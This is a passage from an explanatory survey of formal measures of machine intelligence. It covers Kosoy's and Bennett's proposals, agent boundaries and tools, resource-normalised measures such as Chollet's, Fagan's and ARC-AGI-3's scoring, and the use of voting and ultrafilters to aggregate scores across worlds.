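The evidential measure ranks A above B because A tends to turn up in rich universes, although B does better in every universe. The causal measure avoids this mistake but prefers the program that takes both boxes and leaves with 0.1. Kosoy therefore uses an updateless measure:

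I(q) = Σ w(H) × E(U | H produces program q), summed over all hypotheses H, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1

The supposition that H produces q is often false, since H may already determine that someone writes a different program. Kosoy therefore carries the logical analysis as far as possible without proving the supposition false. This works in a simple version of Newcomb's problem because proving what follows from a choice is easier than proving which choice the program makes.

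Someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes will reject the last column, saying that the predictor rewards a certain kind of program rather than intelligence. The dispute mostly doesn't arise for Legg and Hutter's measure, because their worlds can't inspect the agent's program. Once the agent is part of the world, two evaluators who agree on all the facts can disagree about which agent is the most intelligent because they disagree about rational choice.

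Kosoy's measure has other drawbacks. Nobody has a simple description of the highest-scoring program, and the evaluator has to choose N and t. If t is too small, the agent can't trust its own reasoning enough to learn anything. Kosoy conjectures that t has a sharp threshold above which the agent can build on what it knows. Kosoy and Appel later took a different approach in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where hypotheses cover both physical states and computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs, so one can find the agent by looking for its computation, without specifying in advance which piece of matter it is.

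### Software and its interpreter

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to scoring software at all, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the reality in which the software succeeds or fails. A command that turns one robot left may turn another right, so the same f₁ can succeed with one f₂ and fail with another. Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective, and calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

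Bennett's argument is right about source code, but Legg and Hutter score policies. A policy already fixes the actions, so it corresponds to f₂(f₁). As evidence, Bennett cites Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI can do badly when its reference machine differs from the measure's. But AIXI's reference machine determines its initial beliefs, which is different from running a finished program. Bennett's argument is stronger against people who call a program intelligent without saying what it runs on.

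The proposed remedy replaces f₃(f₂(f₁)) with f₂(f₃(f₁)). The laws of nature become the only interpreter, and the mind becomes part of the reality they interpret. Bennett describes that reality as a set of possible states. A fact is the set of states in which it holds, and the vocabulary he ties to each body is a finite set of such facts.

In this framework, intelligence is the ability to generalise from few examples. Bennett measures a policy by its "weakness", the number of possible outputs it permits. Suppose a learner has seen ten games of chess. "Play one of these ten games" and "follow the rules of chess" both fit the examples, but the rules permit far more games, so they are the weaker policy and more likely to suit a new game. Bennett proves that, within a given vocabulary, no other criterion for choosing between policies lets a learner generalise from fewer examples. In experiments,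 weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

To find the limit for all possible bodies, Bennett also scores vocabularies:

ε(γ) = the largest value of |E(π)| − |O(γ)| among the correct policies π for task γ

|E(π)| is the weakness of the policy and |O(γ)| is the number of correct outputs. If a task has 10 correct outputs and its weakest correct policy permits 1,000, the result is 990. A larger number means that the vocabulary leaves more room to generalise. The most intelligent behaviour uses the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary where this number is highest.

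The remedy relies on its own assumptions. The proof about weakness depends on Bennett giving every task equal weight, and finding the best vocabulary would require searching an infinite space. Bennett also relies on pancomputationalism, the view that everything is a computing system. Someone who rejects that view has less reason to treat the laws of nature as an interpreter. Bennett later described the framework as moving the problem of interpretation outside the environment, which does not by itself solve it.

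### With and without the notebook

Bennett gives the example of someone who solves a mathematical problem with pen and paper, doing part of the thinking on the page. If the pen and paper count as part of the agent, the person has a different policy with them than without them, and so is two different agents on Legg and Hutter's measure. If they count as part of the world, the person is one agent in two worlds.

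In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. In an example they take from Niels Bohr, a stick may or may not count as part of the person using it. They argue that whether something acts, has a goal or adapts also depends on the observer's choices. They suggest that one might choose the boundary that best predicts or explains behaviour, but they leave open how to choose it. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't settle whether intelligence requires agency.

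Moving the boundary can be harmless. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a game-playing program that shrinks the screen image before analysing it. The program plays the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the game.

Jiang gives a smaller example in which two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The program can't tell the situations apart. If we treat this limitation as part of the agent, the world contains two situations, worth 1 and 0. If we treat it as part of the world, there is a single situation worth 0.5. The program earns 0.5 on average either way, but a standard theorem guarantees only −0.5 under the first description and 0.5 under the second.

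If we add a second action that earns 1 exactly where the first earns 0, an agent that could tell the situations apart would earn 1. Our program therefore earns half of the best possible reward if we count the blurring as part of the agent, and all of it if we count the blurring as part of the world. This makes scores based on reward earned safer here than scores that compare an agent with the best possible one.

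Tools cause a more practical problem. Suppose language model X uses a calculator well and language model Y uses it badly. One world, with a weight of 1/4, involves writing essays, where the calculator doesn't help. The other, with a weight of 1/8, involves keeping accounts.

| Model | Essays | Accounts without calculator | Accounts with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

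If the calculator belongs to the world, each world that contains one needs a longer program. Suppose the calculator adds 3 bits to the program, which divides the world's weight by 8.

| Set-up | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator is part of the agent | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| No calculator anywhere | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Calculator is part of every world | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Each world counts once with a calculator and once without | 0.208 | 0.269 |

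X scores higher than Y whenever it always has the calculator, whether the calculator counts as part of the agent or part of the world. Putting the calculator in every world adds 3 bits to each world's description, which divides both scores by 8 and doesn't change their order. (On a real reference machine the added length would vary, since a world about accounts may already contain code for arithmetic.) Y scores higher if the calculator is sometimes missing. A real calculator would take far more than 3 bits to describe, so if only some worlds contained one, those worlds would have very little weight.

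An evaluator who compares models has to say whether the tools are available in every test, because the same model can get different scores with and without them. Whether the tools count as part of the model matters less, but it does affect the score when the evaluator penalizes the use of energy or computing time. It then determines whether the energy or time used by a tool such as a calculator counts against the model.

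The choice of boundary also matters when the tool can be lost or damaged. Suppose a person earns 0.9 with a notebook and 0.2 without it, and there is a 30% chance that someone steals the notebook before the test starts. If the notebook belongs to the world, the person's value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it belongs to the agent, the standard picture cannot directly describe the theft, because in that picture nothing in the world can remove part of the agent. Rain that smudges the pages causes the same difficulty. Under Lewandowski and colleagues' condition, the person and the notebook can count as one agent with an ordinary boundary only if the rain on the page counts as one of the agent's observations.

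## Counting the resources an agent uses

The specialist S used one unit of computing in each world and the generalist G used four, but so far this has not affected their scores. Dividing each score by the computing used puts S well ahead with the weights from either reference machine.

| | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| First weights, computing ignored | 0.256 | 0.238 |
| First weights, divided by computing | 0.256 | 0.059 |
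| Second weights, computing ignored | 0.169 | 0.250 |
| Second weights, divided by computing | 0.169 | 0.063 |

Counting experience instead could reverse this. Suppose that before the test S practised for 5,000 rounds in each world and G for 1,000. Per thousand rounds of practice, S scores 0.051 and G 0.238 with the first weights, and S scores 0.034 and G 0.250 with the second, so G now leads with both.

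### Whether to charge at all

Legg and Hutter's measure can give the same score to a program that tries every possible sequence of moves and one that finds the right move immediately. Many people would call only the second program intelligent and attribute the first one's success to its hardware. Efficiency also affects what an agent can do in practice, because time and computing power are limited.

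Legg and Hutter left computing out of their measure because they thought limits on it were either too obvious to state or irrelevant to intelligence. They still consider efficiency important, and describe finding the algorithms that give the most intelligence per unit of computing as a key goal of AI research. This treats intelligence and computing as two separate quantities. Someone who defines intelligence as efficiency could accept all their measurements and disagree only about which quantity to call intelligence.

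A reader's comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives another reason not to penalise an agent for the resources it uses. The reader argues that something is a resource only if using it for one goal leaves less for other goals. An agent pursuing its ultimate goal has no other goals to save for, so it makes no sense to criticise it for using too much. On this view, a tester who cares about electricity should include the electricity bill in the goal. That isn't possible in Legg and Hutter's worlds, which respond only to an agent's actions and not to how it computes them. The tester would need either an agent that is part of its world or a separate penalty for electricity use.

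### Bits of optimization per unit of resource

Yudkowsky's proposal can be written as:

intelligence = log₂(1/p) / R

Here p is, as before, the share of possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved, and R is the amount of resources it used. The score is higher when p and R are smaller, and it can be compared between agents that want different things.

One reader of Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) complained that the number of bits does not depend on how many attempts the agent made. But dividing the bits by the number of attempts penalizes long searches too heavily. A blind search that tests 1,000 random options will typically find one in the top thousandth, which is worth about 10 bits. With a million tests, it will get about 20 bits. The bits per attempt fall from 0.01 to 0.00002, so the same method looks 500 times less efficient only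 because it ran longer.

Some easy tasks also count for a huge number of bits. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader imagines having to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the possible outputs succeed, so a few lines of code achieve 9,999,999 bits of optimization with hardly any computing. Producing a pleasant song of the same length would take far more work but count for fewer bits, because many songs are pleasant. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because people immediately think of the short program that solves it. A searcher that could only submit random answers and learn whether they were right would find it harder than the song. The number of bits therefore measures how rare the result is, not how hard it is to find a good method.

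### Reward per unit of computing

Goertzel introduced efficient pragmatic general intelligence in 2010. It takes pragmatic general intelligence and divides by computational effort. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* gives the formula:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T) × η(Q) / Q, summed over worlds μ, goals g, time intervals T and amounts Q

Q is an amount of resources, combining time, memory and energy into one number. η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount while pursuing the goal in that world over that interval. The other symbols are the same as before. If an agent always uses the same amount, the formula divides its expected reward by Q, as in the table for S and G.

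The formula can give misleading scores when the amount of computing varies between runs, because it multiplies the average reward by the average of 1/Q. Suppose an agent always spends 100 units and earns a reward of 1, which gives it an intelligence score of 0.01. Now suppose it gives up after one unit half the time and earns nothing in those runs. Its average reward falls to 0.5, but the average of 1/Q rises to 0.505, so its score rises to about 0.25, roughly 25 times higher than before. Dividing the reward from each run by the computing used in that run before averaging would fix this, since the agent that gives up would then score only 0.005.

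### Prior knowledge and practice

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) examines François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts the information a system uses instead of its computing. Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He worries that developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. For example, a program that looks up the most similar situation in an enormous table of past games could play a video game very well, but it would fail as soon as something new happened.

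In Chollet's set-up, the system trains on a task and then produces a "skill program", which has to handle new situations without the system's help. A neural network's training procedure would be the system, and the finished network that plays the game would be the skill program. A series of training situations, with the system's responses and the feedback it gets, is called a curriculum. The intelligence of a system is then:

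I = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E), summed over the curricula C that lead the system to a solution

- The scope is the set of tasks on which the evaluator wants to judge the system.
- ω is the value of solving the task. It is subjective, and it also puts skill at different tasks on one scale.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as a solution.
- P(C) is the probability of the curriculum. Curricula that don't lead to a solution add nothing, so unreliable learners score lower.
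- GD is the generalization difficulty, which is high if the best behaviour in training is a poor guide to what the system must do later.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
- E is experience, the relevant information that is new to the system during training. Noise doesn't count, nor does repetition of what the system has already learned.

The last three are shares of the length of the shortest solution, so each is a ratio of Kolmogorov complexities:

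GD = K(solution | training solution, initial system) / K(solution)

P = [K(solution) − K(solution | initial system)] / K(solution)

E = Σ [K(solution | system at step t) − K(solution | system and data at step t)] / K(solution), summed over training steps

K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

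Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 1,000 bits. The learner in the table starts with 200 relevant bits and gets 300 from practice. Someone who had the initial system and the training solution would still need 400 bits to write the full solution. The second system has more knowledge built in, and the third starts with the whole solution.

| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) | The same with a million extra bits |
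|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 | about 2,001 |
| More built in | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 | about 1,429 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the fifth column, as Chollet intended, the learner scores highest and the system that knew the answer from the start scores zero, however skilful its program is.

The last column applies Gurevich's objection that changing the reference machine can drastically change a ratio of two complexities. Gurevich imagines a wasteful programming language in which every program needs a million more bits. A generalization difficulty of 1/100 then becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The effect on the whole score is even larger, because the extra bits cancel out in the numerators of P and E, which are differences, but not in the numerator of GD. The score of the system with the built-in solution therefore rises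 from 0 to 1,000, half the learner's score.

Gurevich accepts that choosing an economical language with little built-in information would avoid this. But the quantities would still be uncomputable, and Gurevich points out that no computable estimate can stay within a fixed number of bits of the true value. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on this mathematics, which is better used as inspiration than applied literally. That seems right, since one can compare learners with similar knowledge and practice without calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

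### Counting moves

*ARC-AGI-3* replaces these quantities with action efficiency, the number of moves an agent needs the first time it encounters an environment. A move is a turn in which the agent acts on the environment. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count as moves.

Each environment has several levels, and the score for a completed level is:

level score = (human moves / agent moves)², up to a limit

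Ten people try each environment. The human figure for a level is the upper-median number of moves among those who complete it, such as the third-best result out of five. The agent's score is the human figure divided by the agent's number of moves, squared. If the human figure is 10 moves and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1%. Squaring penalizes wasted moves more steeply, so an agent that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25% instead of 50%.

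The limit is meant to stop a loophole on one level from outweighing an agent's results on the others. Without it, an agent that finished a 20-move level in two moves would have a ratio of 10. According to the paper, no level can score above 115%, but its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132%.

This scoring rewards an agent for working out quickly how an environment behaves and then acting on a plan. It penalizes trial and error in the environment but not simulated trial and error, so an agent with an accurate internal model can test thousands of plans without lowering its score. Unlike Chollet's formula, it doesn't subtract anything for prior knowledge. The designers instead try to make such knowledge useless by avoiding language and cultural symbols, keeping most of the environments private, and making them unlike existing games.

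### Energy and irreversible information

Physical measures are meant to count resource use in the same way for brains, computer chips and bacteria. They rely on Landauer's principle that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat.

Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as:

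χ = W / I_irr

W is the goal-directed work that the agent causes in its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. If an agent only watches an avalanche that would have happened anyway, the avalanche doesn't count toward W. I_irr is the amount of information the agent processes irreversibly, for instance by erasing it or merging two memory states into one. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

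The ratio rewards agents that achieve large physical effects with little information processing, which isn't always a sign of intelligence. A switch that opens a dam processes one bit and releases the energy of a lake, so it has an enormous χ if the goal is to empty the lake. A mathematician who proves a theorem has a low χ because the work has little physical effect. Fagan says the definition doesn't directly measure success at tasks.

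Fagan also uses the ratio to decide where the agent ends. Among the boundaries that meet certain conditions, Fagan chooses the one that maximises efficiency. One condition is that outside influences reach the agent only through the boundary. A notebook therefore counts as part of the person who uses it if including it raises the ratio. This rule settles many cases that would otherwise depend on the observer, but it gives every agent the boundary that makes it look most efficient. Fagan also wants the boundary to maximise a second ratio, the work done per nat of information the agent preserves, and the two ratios may favour different boundaries.

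Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that Fagan's ratio measures an agent's effect on the world and not the quality of what it has learned. Djordjevic has a related complaint about other recent measures. One, by Takahashi and Hayashi, counts all learned structure per joule, whether or not it is useful. Another, by Perrier, compares energy use with a behavioural score taken from elsewhere. Djordjevic's own formula is:

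acquisition efficiency = ΔC_u / W_diss

C_u, the useful information, is the information in the system's internal state about what matters for its goal, beyond what is in its past observations. ΔC_u is the increase in C_u during learning, and W_diss is the energy lost as heat.

In Djordjevic's toy example, three learners see two bits in each of eight rounds, and only the first bit determines the right action. One learner stores the first bit, another stores all four combinations of the two bits, and the third stores only the second bit. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 varied environments in which each learner succeeds.

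| Learner | Useful bits | Energy lost, in Landauer minimums | Useful bits per minimum | Environments handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the relevant bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| Stores the whole table | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 54% |
| Stores the irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The first two learners both get every training round right, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. The example explains the formula well, but it is weak evidence that compact learners save energy, because the difference in efficiency follows from Djordjevic's assumption that the table takes three erasures per round and the single bit takes two.

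A physical measure doesn't have to charge for energy at all. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, scores a system by how much more likely it makes outcomes that are valid but would rarely happen by themselves:

lift = (probability with the system − probability without it) / probability without it

If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance and the system brings it about half the time, the lift is about 500,000. Which outcomes count as valid depends on the field. A valid outcome might be a coherent sentence for a text generator, or survival for an organism. Chattopadhyay proves that power alone isn't enough for a high lift. If a system can make any outcome at most 1,000 times likelier, but recognises only a tenth of the rare valid outcomes with its internal model, its lift is at most about 100.

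Lift is closer to Yudkowsky's bits of optimization than to Fagan's ratio, because it compares the result with chance and doesn't divide by the resources the system used. The energy needed to measure, remember and act limits what is physically possible but isn't part of the score. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, therefore has an extremely high lift before accounting for the energy its work requires.

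### Cheap agents, exchange rates and the cost of design

An agent that always repeats the same action might earn 0.05 in each of the three worlds and use a thousandth of a unit of computing. Its weighted total would be about 0.022, less than a tenth of what S or G scores with the first weights. But its score divided by computing would be about 22, far above S's 0.256. If it used only a millionth of a unit, it would score about 22,000. Some worlds give reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can earn something with almost no computing, and the ratio has no upper limit.

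Djordjevic acknowledges that acquisition efficiency grows without limit as the energy lost approaches zero, and relies on Landauer's minimum to keep it finite. But the minimum applies to each erased bit, so the efficiency can still be very large if a learner erases almost nothing. Fagan's ratio is undefined for an agent that processes no information irreversibly. Fagan argues that such an agent couldn't have a lasting effect on the world, but this argument doesn't cover the switch on the dam, which processes very little information but still some.

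*ARC-AGI-3* avoids the problem by giving no credit for unfinished levels and little extra credit for beating the human result. Both rules require a clear point of completion and a human result for every level, and most of the worlds in Legg and Hutter's measure have neither.

A ratio that counts several resources also needs a common unit for them. Suppose we count both computing and practice for S and G, and treat one unit of computing as equal to 1,000 rounds of practice. S has then used 6 units per world and G has used 5. With the first weights, G scores higher, 0.048 to 0.043. If a unit of computing equals 2,000 rounds instead, S has used 7 units and G 9, and S scores higher, 0.037 to 0.026. Goertzel's Q is a single number, so it doesn't show which conversion was used.

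In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky explains why it is hard to find the right exchange rate between resources by studying the agents. If a mind would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using processing. Market prices would supply a rate, but they depend on how well buyers value things, and a more capable system might value the same resources very differently. Energy is a common unit for some purposes, but it doesn't account for practice or time, since a slow computation can use less energy than a fast one and still finish too late.

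Evaluators must also decide whether to count the resources used to build the agent. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises Yudkowsky's original essay, gives the options of dividing by the resources the system needs or by the amount of optimization that went into the system beforehand. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that the programmers had to build Deep Blue only once, whereas Deep Blue had to work through every game.

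The number of runs can therefore change the ranking. Suppose S took 300 units of computing to develop and G took 30. If each agent runs only three times, S averages 101 units per run, including development, and G averages 14, so G is far more efficient with the first weights. Development computing adds less to the average as the number of runs grows, and S becomes more efficient than G at the 81st run.

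The same question arises for Yudkowsky's comparison of human engineers with natural selection, which needed 3.85 billion years and some 10⁴⁴ experiments. Natural selection also produced the engineers' brains, and if we counted the resources this took against the engineers, most of their advantage would disappear. Chollet's formula gives a different answer because it penalizes a system for the knowledge it starts with, but not for the resources used to acquire that knowledge. A fact that evolution took a million years to encode in an animal's genes counts the same as one that a programmer typed in a minute.

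### Giving every agent the same budget

A tester can also set a resource limit and compare what agents achieve within it, instead of dividing scores by resource use. Orseau and Ring do this with their bounded agents, and Kosoy does it with a machine that must act at every cycle. The agent that repeats one action then keeps its score of 0.022, however few resources it uses. The tester can also limit time, memory and energy separately, without converting one into another.

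The size of the budget can still determine which agent scores higher. With the second weights and a budget of four units per world, G beats S by 0.250 to 0.169. With a budget of one unit, G has to stop early. If it then scores only 0.2 in each world, its overall score falls to about 0.088, and S wins. Agents that stay within the budget are also scored only on success, so one that uses 1% of its allowance ties with an equally successful one that uses all of it.

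*ARC-AGI-3* uses a budget as well as its ratio. To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the median number of human moves on a level. An agent that finished the level at that point would score only about 4%, so stopping it has little effect on its score.

Yudkowsky concedes that comparing performance at equal resources may give only a partial ordering, in which some minds can't be ranked against each other. This would happen if one mind did better with a small computer and another with a large one. Hanson suggested using a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. For S and G, this would mean recording their results at many levels of computing and practice. The results would show which of them gains more from extra resources, and a reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed the ability to gain from them as a further sign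 of intelligence.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds in general. A production function needs a list of tasks, inputs and outputs, but a creative mind may bypass the usual tasks, and products such as essays have no standard unit. These obstacles are serious when we know nothing about the mind being measured, but they matter less in a test, where the tester has already chosen the tasks and the scoring.

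### Separate scores for capability and efficiency

Djordjevic keeps capability and efficiency apart. Capability, or "adaptive reach", is the average probability that a system achieves its goal across a chosen range of environments:

A(π) = the average of S(π, e) over environments e

S(π, e) is the probability of success in environment e. The need for this separate score is clearest for a system that has finished learning. Its useful information no longer increases, so its acquisition efficiency is zero, even if it succeeds in every environment. The efficiency ratio alone would therefore give it the same score as a system that never learns or succeeds at anything.

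The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs *ARC-AGI-3*, also publishes two numbers for each system, plotting its score against the cost of the run. The score doesn't include computing, but the plot partly makes up for this by showing when a good result was expensive. McCane's framework for intervention complexity also describes an agent by two numbers, but the second is how fast the agent improves with experience.

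Goertzel's approach to agents with several goals avoids weighing the goals against each other, and it can treat low use of time, memory and energy as further goals. With the first weights, S scores higher than G and uses less computing, so S is better at any exchange rate between score and computing. With the second weights, G scores 0.250 using four units and S scores 0.169 using one, so neither is better on both score and computing.

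Someone choosing between them in the second case still needs an exchange rate. G scores 0.081 higher but uses three more units of computing, a gain of 0.027 per unit. G is the better choice if the user considers that gain worth a unit of computing, and otherwise S is.

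## Combining the results into a score or a ranking

Apart from the weights, Legg and Hutter's sum counts a reward of 0.5 the same in every world. Suppose someone halves every reward in world 1. The task and the best way to play stay the same, but with the first weights, S's score falls from 0.256 to about 0.144 and G's from 0.238 to 0.175, so G now ranks above S.

Halving a world's rewards has the same effect as halving its weight, because 1/4 × (0.9 × 1/2) equals 1/8 × 0.9. An evaluator who chooses the weights but lets someone else set the size of the rewards therefore gives up control of the weights too. Legg and Hutter's rule that total reward never exceeds 1 doesn't prevent this, since the world with halved rewards also satisfies it. Both versions belong to their set of worlds, and the reference machine determines how much each one counts.

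An evaluator could rescale every world's results so that the worst possible total becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. This assumes that perfect play in tic-tac-toe is worth as much as perfect play in chess. It also makes the scores depend on results that nobody achieves. If world 1 had a hidden jackpot that doubled the best possible total, S's 0.9 and G's 0.5 would become 0.45 and 0.25, and G would win again.

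### What kind of number a reward is

On an ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The gap between first and second place may be a minute or an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also have meaning, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

A weighted sum requires an interval scale in each world and the same unit across worlds. Adding a rise of ten degrees Celsius to a rise of ten degrees Fahrenheit gives a meaningless total, even though each is an interval scale. The worlds don't need to share a zero point, because adding 0.1 to every agent's score in world 1 would raise both totals by 0.025 and leave the order unchanged.

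Many results don't meet these conditions. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for ranking AI systems by voting rules, points out that people can often say which of two systems they prefer, but not by how much. Hernández-Orallo (2018) similarly argues in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that averaging across different tasks might not make sense, even though averaging repeated attempts at one task is fine.

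### Letting the worlds vote

One way to avoid comparing rewards between worlds is to treat each world as a vote for the agent that does better there. G then beats S by two worlds to one, and rescaling the rewards can't change that. The margin of victory doesn't matter either, so under the voting scheme in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, winning a world by 10,000 counts the same as winning it by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that every world has an equivalent version with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

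Voting runs into trouble with three or more candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a benchmark that tests older language models on 57 subjects. The voters here are three measures of performance instead of worlds. On formal logic they ranked three models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
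| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. For example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added a sixteenth model, Llama 2. It then ranked below GPT-3.5, although the results for both were unchanged.

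The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule is free of such problems. If there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule can turn every possible pattern of votes into a consistent ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters compare those two.
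- There is no dictator, a single voter whose preferences the ranking always follows.

### Ultrafilters

Alexander uses a gap in Arrow's theorem, which covers only finite numbers of voters. There are infinitely many worlds. For infinitely many voters, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules meeting the first two conditions correspond to mathematical objects called ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a list of winning sets of worlds that obeys four rules:

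- The empty set doesn't win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The worlds that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- For any set of worlds, either that set wins or the set of all the other worlds does.

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the worlds where A earns more form a winning set. The third rule makes the ranking consistent. If A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every world the two sets share, and those shared worlds also form a winning set.

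With only three worlds, majority voting breaks the third rule. Worlds 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do worlds 1 and 3, but their overlap, world 1 alone, does not. The list of all sets that contain world 1 obeys all four rules. It makes world 1 a dictator, meaning that results in world 1 alone decide the comparison, so S beats G because S does better in world 1.

Every ultrafilter on a finite number of worlds has a dictator. If the worlds are split into two groups, exactly one group belongs to the ultrafilter. That group can be split again in the same way until only one world is left, and that world is the dictator. With infinitely many worlds, the splitting may never end, and mathematicians have proved that there are "free" ultrafilters, which have no dictator.

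With a free ultrafilter, no finite set of worlds can decide the ranking either, because repeatedly splitting such a set would lead to a dictator, a single world that decides the ranking alone. The results of S and G in their three worlds therefore don't affect which of them ranks higher, and neither would their results in a billion worlds. On Legg and Hutter's measure, however, a finite set of worlds determines nearly the whole score.

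### What the ultrafilter comparison proves and costs

Alexander likes this comparison because it allows proofs about the relative intelligence of related agents. In one theorem, a team of A and B waits for the first observation, then acts as A if it is even and as B if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

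A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. In the table, worlds that start with an even number and worlds that start with an odd number have equal weight.

| Agent | Even worlds | Odd worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

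A and B both have higher averages than their rivals but form the worse team, because each acts in the half of the worlds where it is weak. This can't happen with an ultrafilter, since either the even worlds or the odd worlds form a winning set and the other half has no influence. If the even worlds are the winning set, A already ranks below A′ on its own.

Suppose the team swaps roles, so that B acts in even worlds and A in odd ones, and the team now earns 0.9 everywhere. Alexander proves that any team of this kind is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, so the ultrafilter ranks the team level with an agent that earns 0.9 in half of the worlds and 0.4 in the rest. This is a serious drawback in a comparison meant to capture success in a wide range of worlds, because the team succeeds in twice as many worlds as that agent but ranks no higher.

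Other theorems concern agents that stop trying once they have earned a certain total. An agent never ranks below a version of itself that quits early, provided that no world gives negative rewards. With negative rewards, quitting can protect what the agent has already earned, and Alexander concludes that the ranking should then depend on how much risk the evaluator is willing to take.

Someone also has to choose the ultrafilter. The choice can change which agent counts as more intelligent, because one free ultrafilter may treat the even-numbered worlds as decisive and another the odd-numbered ones. Alexander sees this as an advantage, since different ultrafilters may measure different kinds of intelligence. But he criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure partly for depending on a choice of reference machine, which can at least be written down, whereas logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit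 a free ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that his comparison can't be used for actual calculations.

Arrow's theorem assumes that any pattern of votes is possible, but real votes may follow a simpler pattern, which gives a tester with finitely many worlds another way around the theorem. For example, each measure may rank models of one size highest and rank other models lower the further they are from that size. Majority voting among an odd number of measures then never produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues checked about 199,000 combinations of subjects, models and measures, and the majority ranking was consistent in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. It was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Voting therefore works best when the measures mostly agree, but the choice of rule also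 matters least in those cases.

### The worst case, and rules in between

A cautious evaluator might judge each agent by its worst result, which is 0.1 for S and 0.5 for G. This prevents a high result in one world from making up for failure in another. If the test included all computable worlds, every agent's worst result would be 0, because some worlds never give any reward. The evaluator therefore has to choose a limited set of worlds first.

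Ranking by the worst case also requires more comparability than ranking by a weighted sum. If every agent's total in world 1 fell by 0.45, a weighted sum would still rank S and G in the same order as before. But G's worst result would drop to 0.05 while S's stayed at 0.1, so S would rank higher by worst case. To identify an agent's worst result, the evaluator must be able to compare levels of success across worlds, not just gains.

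Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst case:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

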